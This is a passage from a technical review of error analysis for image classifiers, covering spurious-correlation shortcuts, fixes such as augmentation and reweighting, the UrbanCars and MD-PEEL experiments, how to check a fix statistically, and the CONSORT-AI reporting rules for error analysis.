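**Collecting data.** More data will not help if it contains the same spurious correlation. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that a standard network classified only 48% of ImageNet's cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all images. Many carton photographs in the training set had a Chinese watermark, but none in the validation set did. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered the network's overall accuracy to 49%. CLIP models trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more were also more likely to recognize a carton with a watermark. Web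 photographs of cartons often have one, so a team would need to look specifically for cartons without watermarks.

**Augmentation.** Li and colleagues also added watermarks to random training images, so that a watermark no longer indicated a carton. After they retrained the last layer, the watermark lowered the network's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points instead of 25.4.

However, altered images can do harm if they no longer match their labels. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a network on photographs with swapped backgrounds to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its accuracy in the group where it did worst was 93.4%, but this fell to 63.4% when 5% of the altered photographs also had the wrong kind of bird pasted in.

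**Reweighting** gives more influence to training examples that contradict a spurious correlation, so it works only if there are enough of them. In another of Alavi's experiments, a network had to tell cats from dogs in 8,000 images with four misleading cues, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. The expected number of images with all four cues pointing to the wrong animal was only 0.05, so there was nothing to reweight. A reweighting method reached 34% accuracy on its worst group, while randomizing the cues in the training images reached 71%.

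**Changing the architecture.** Adding a newer component does not always improve a model. Zhang and colleagues used the neural network AlexNet to rescore the boxes of two pedestrian detectors. The miss rate of a weak detector fell from 48.0% to 28.5%, but the miss rate of their best detector rose from 12.9% to 17.2%.

A classifier can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the image to a person. Suppose it makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and the 200 images with the lowest confidence contain 60 of them. If it abstains on those 200, it makes 40 errors on the other 800, and its error rate falls from 10% to 5%. But a person then has to examine 200 images, including 140 that the classifier would have got right. Abstention also doesn't prevent errors made with high confidence, which may include many of those caused by spurious correlations.

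### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Researchers often use the word "shortcut" for a spurious correlation that a classifier relies on. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study what happens when the data contains two shortcuts. The task is to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a city car, and 95% have a matching object beside them, such as a fire hydrant for a city car or a cow for a country car.

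The table shows accuracies calculated from the published results. The reweighting method, group DRO, gives more weight to the groups on which the model does worst.

| Training method | Typical mix of images | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Reweighting by background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
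| Reweighting by object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Reweighting by both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Reweighting by background made the classifier better on cars against misleading backgrounds but much worse on cars beside a misleading object. A team that tested only the backgrounds would have considered the fix a success. General-purpose augmentation can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy to 92% on images with misleading objects but lowered it to 52% on images with misleading backgrounds.

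Li and colleagues report the same pattern on ImageNet, but some of that evidence is weak. For example, augmentation that varied the texture of the training images increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the increase amounts to three images.

Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image. Another small classifier estimates which alteration a new image resembles and gives the matching layer more weight. The method worked well on UrbanCars, but it requires the team to know every shortcut in advance. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that tests of this kind confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcuts, and it may have switched to others that nobody has thought to test.

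#### Why it happens

*MiMu* (2025) proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once but leaves open how shortcuts interact. Alavi offers an explanation based on a simple model in which a classifier adds up the evidence from each cue. Suppose the car itself contributes 1 point to the correct class, and the background and the object each add 2 points if they match the car or subtract 2 if they mislead. The classifier is right if the total is above zero.

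| Image | Standard training | Background ignored | Both cues ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues match | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Only background misleading | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only object misleading | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Both misleading | −3 | −1 | 1 |

When the classifier ignores the background, it starts to misclassify images with a misleading object because the matching background no longer outweighs that object. The classifier relies on the object no more than before. Alavi proves that in this model the accuracy of the worst group never falls as training removes more shortcuts, though other groups may get worse.

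Experiments on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, agreed with the theory. Swapping the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Worst-group accuracy reached 98.2% when Alavi also randomized the watermark. These figures are averages over five training runs. The theory concerns altered training images, so it may not fully explain the reweighting results on UrbanCars.

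In the cat and dog experiment, removing another cue should not have changed accuracy in groups where training had already removed every misleading one. Instead, their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, because the remaining cues had helped the network classify animals it could not otherwise recognize. Removing a shortcut can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary images, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

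### Fixes proposed from a model's own mistakes

Alavi also tested a procedure called MD-PEEL, which automates the path from errors to a fix:

1. Language and vision models compare images that the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those it classifies correctly and most confidently. They suggest differences in context, such as the background.
2. An image editor adds or removes each suggested feature, and another model checks that the edited image still fits its label.
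3. If an edit changes the classifier's scores more than a neutral edit of the same kind does, the procedure retrains the classifier on edited images.

The table shows accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. Spawrious is a collection of dog pictures in which breed and background are correlated.

| Dataset | Standard training | Edits chosen from a prepared list | Edits generated automatically |
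|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Spawrious, easier version | 55.1% | – | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, harder version | 34.1% | – | 46.5% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |

The prepared list already contained the right edits, so those results show only that the procedure can choose among known fixes. The automatically generated edits are a fairer test, and they helped on four of these five datasets.

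On CelebA, the procedure correctly identified gender as the shortcut for blond hair, but the fix failed because the edits meant to change gender did not pass the checks in any run. Alavi concludes that the image editor is the weak point. On the other datasets, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background to the other type.

### Checking whether a fix worked

Suppose a team trains a classifier on extra blurry images and compares the old and new versions on 1,000 held-out images.

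| Images | Errors before | Corrected | Newly created | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurry | 60 | 25 | 3 | 38 |
| Sharp | 40 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |

The fix helped with blurry images, but new errors on sharp ones cancelled more than a third of the gain. Overall, it corrected 30 errors and created 18, which gives a 95% interval for the net change of about 2 more errors to 26 fewer. The team would need more held-out images to be confident that the new version is better overall.

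So that the developers don't see the held-out images, someone outside the team should mark the blurry ones, and the developers should look for new kinds of error in the development set.

Training runs also vary, so the team should train both versions several times and compare the averages. On UrbanCars, the three runs with generated edits ranged from 64.8% to 76.8%, but even the lowest was far above the 20.0% for standard training. On CelebA, the standard deviation between runs was 5.7 points, so the drop from 44.8% to 42.8% could easily be due to chance.

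The comparison also needs a suitable control. For CelebA, Alavi retrained only the last layer on a smaller set of images. Doing the same without any edits gave 43.5%, so the edits account for a drop of only 0.7 points. Similarly, a team that adds 1,000 blurry photographs should compare the result with that of adding 1,000 ordinary ones.

Finally, the team should draw a new random sample of errors from the improved classifier. In the example, blurry images made up 60% of the errors before the fix but only 43% afterward, so the old ranking of projects is out of date. Van Miltenburg and colleagues warn against sampling examples that the developers examined earlier, because the developers have probably fixed those errors. Reviewers comparing two versions should not know which one produced each output. Zhang and colleagues repeated their deletion test after adding the neural network and found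 that background errors were still the main problem, even though the network had removed many of them.

### What a published error analysis should report

Item 19 of CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI systems, covers error analysis. According to *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, a trial report should describe the results of any analysis of performance errors and how the researchers identified the errors, or explain why they did no such analysis. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* sets out a companion checklist, under which researchers should state their plans for the analysis before the trial begins.

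Reviews of published trials disagree about how often researchers follow item 19.

- Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, put the figure at 77% of 65 trials, but they counted "not applicable" as following the item.
- Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found that 27 of 74 reports (36%) met it fully. They looked for how the researchers identified errors, the errors themselves, their implications and ways to reduce the risk.
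- *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* counted only 2 of 19 trials, and 5 of 21 trial plans that included such an analysis.

The stricter reviews probably give a better idea of how much readers can learn about the errors. Even a report that meets the item may include little about individual errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a plan for a further review, counts subgroup analysis as a form of error analysis, so a table of accuracy by age group could qualify even if nobody had examined individual errors. Knowing about the checklist may not be enough to improve reporting, since Ko and colleagues found no significant difference on this item between reports that cited CONSORT-AI and those that did not.

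Error analysis is also often missing outside clinical trials. *Predicting Surgical Difficulty in Rectal Cancer Surgery* reviews studies that apply AI to scans and scores them on a 44-item checklist. Analysis of misclassified cases was one of the two items most often missing, absent from 34 studies. In the text generation conference papers that van Miltenburg and colleagues checked, the share with an error analysis rose from zero in 2010 to 11% in 2020.

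Item 19 leaves the details to the researchers. For readers to judge an analysis of a classifier's errors, it should include:

- the version of the classifier, the dataset and the total number of errors
- how many errors the reviewers read and how they chose them
- the definition of each category, with examples and any priority rule
- how many people sorted the errors, what they could see and how often they agreed before discussion
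- the count for each category, including overlaps, "other" and wrong labels
- how common each property is among correct predictions
- which proposed causes the researchers tested, and how
- the effect of any fix on other categories, including the errors it created

Most of this fits in one table and a page of definitions. Publishing the sorted examples as well, where privacy allows, would let other researchers apply their own categories to the same errors.
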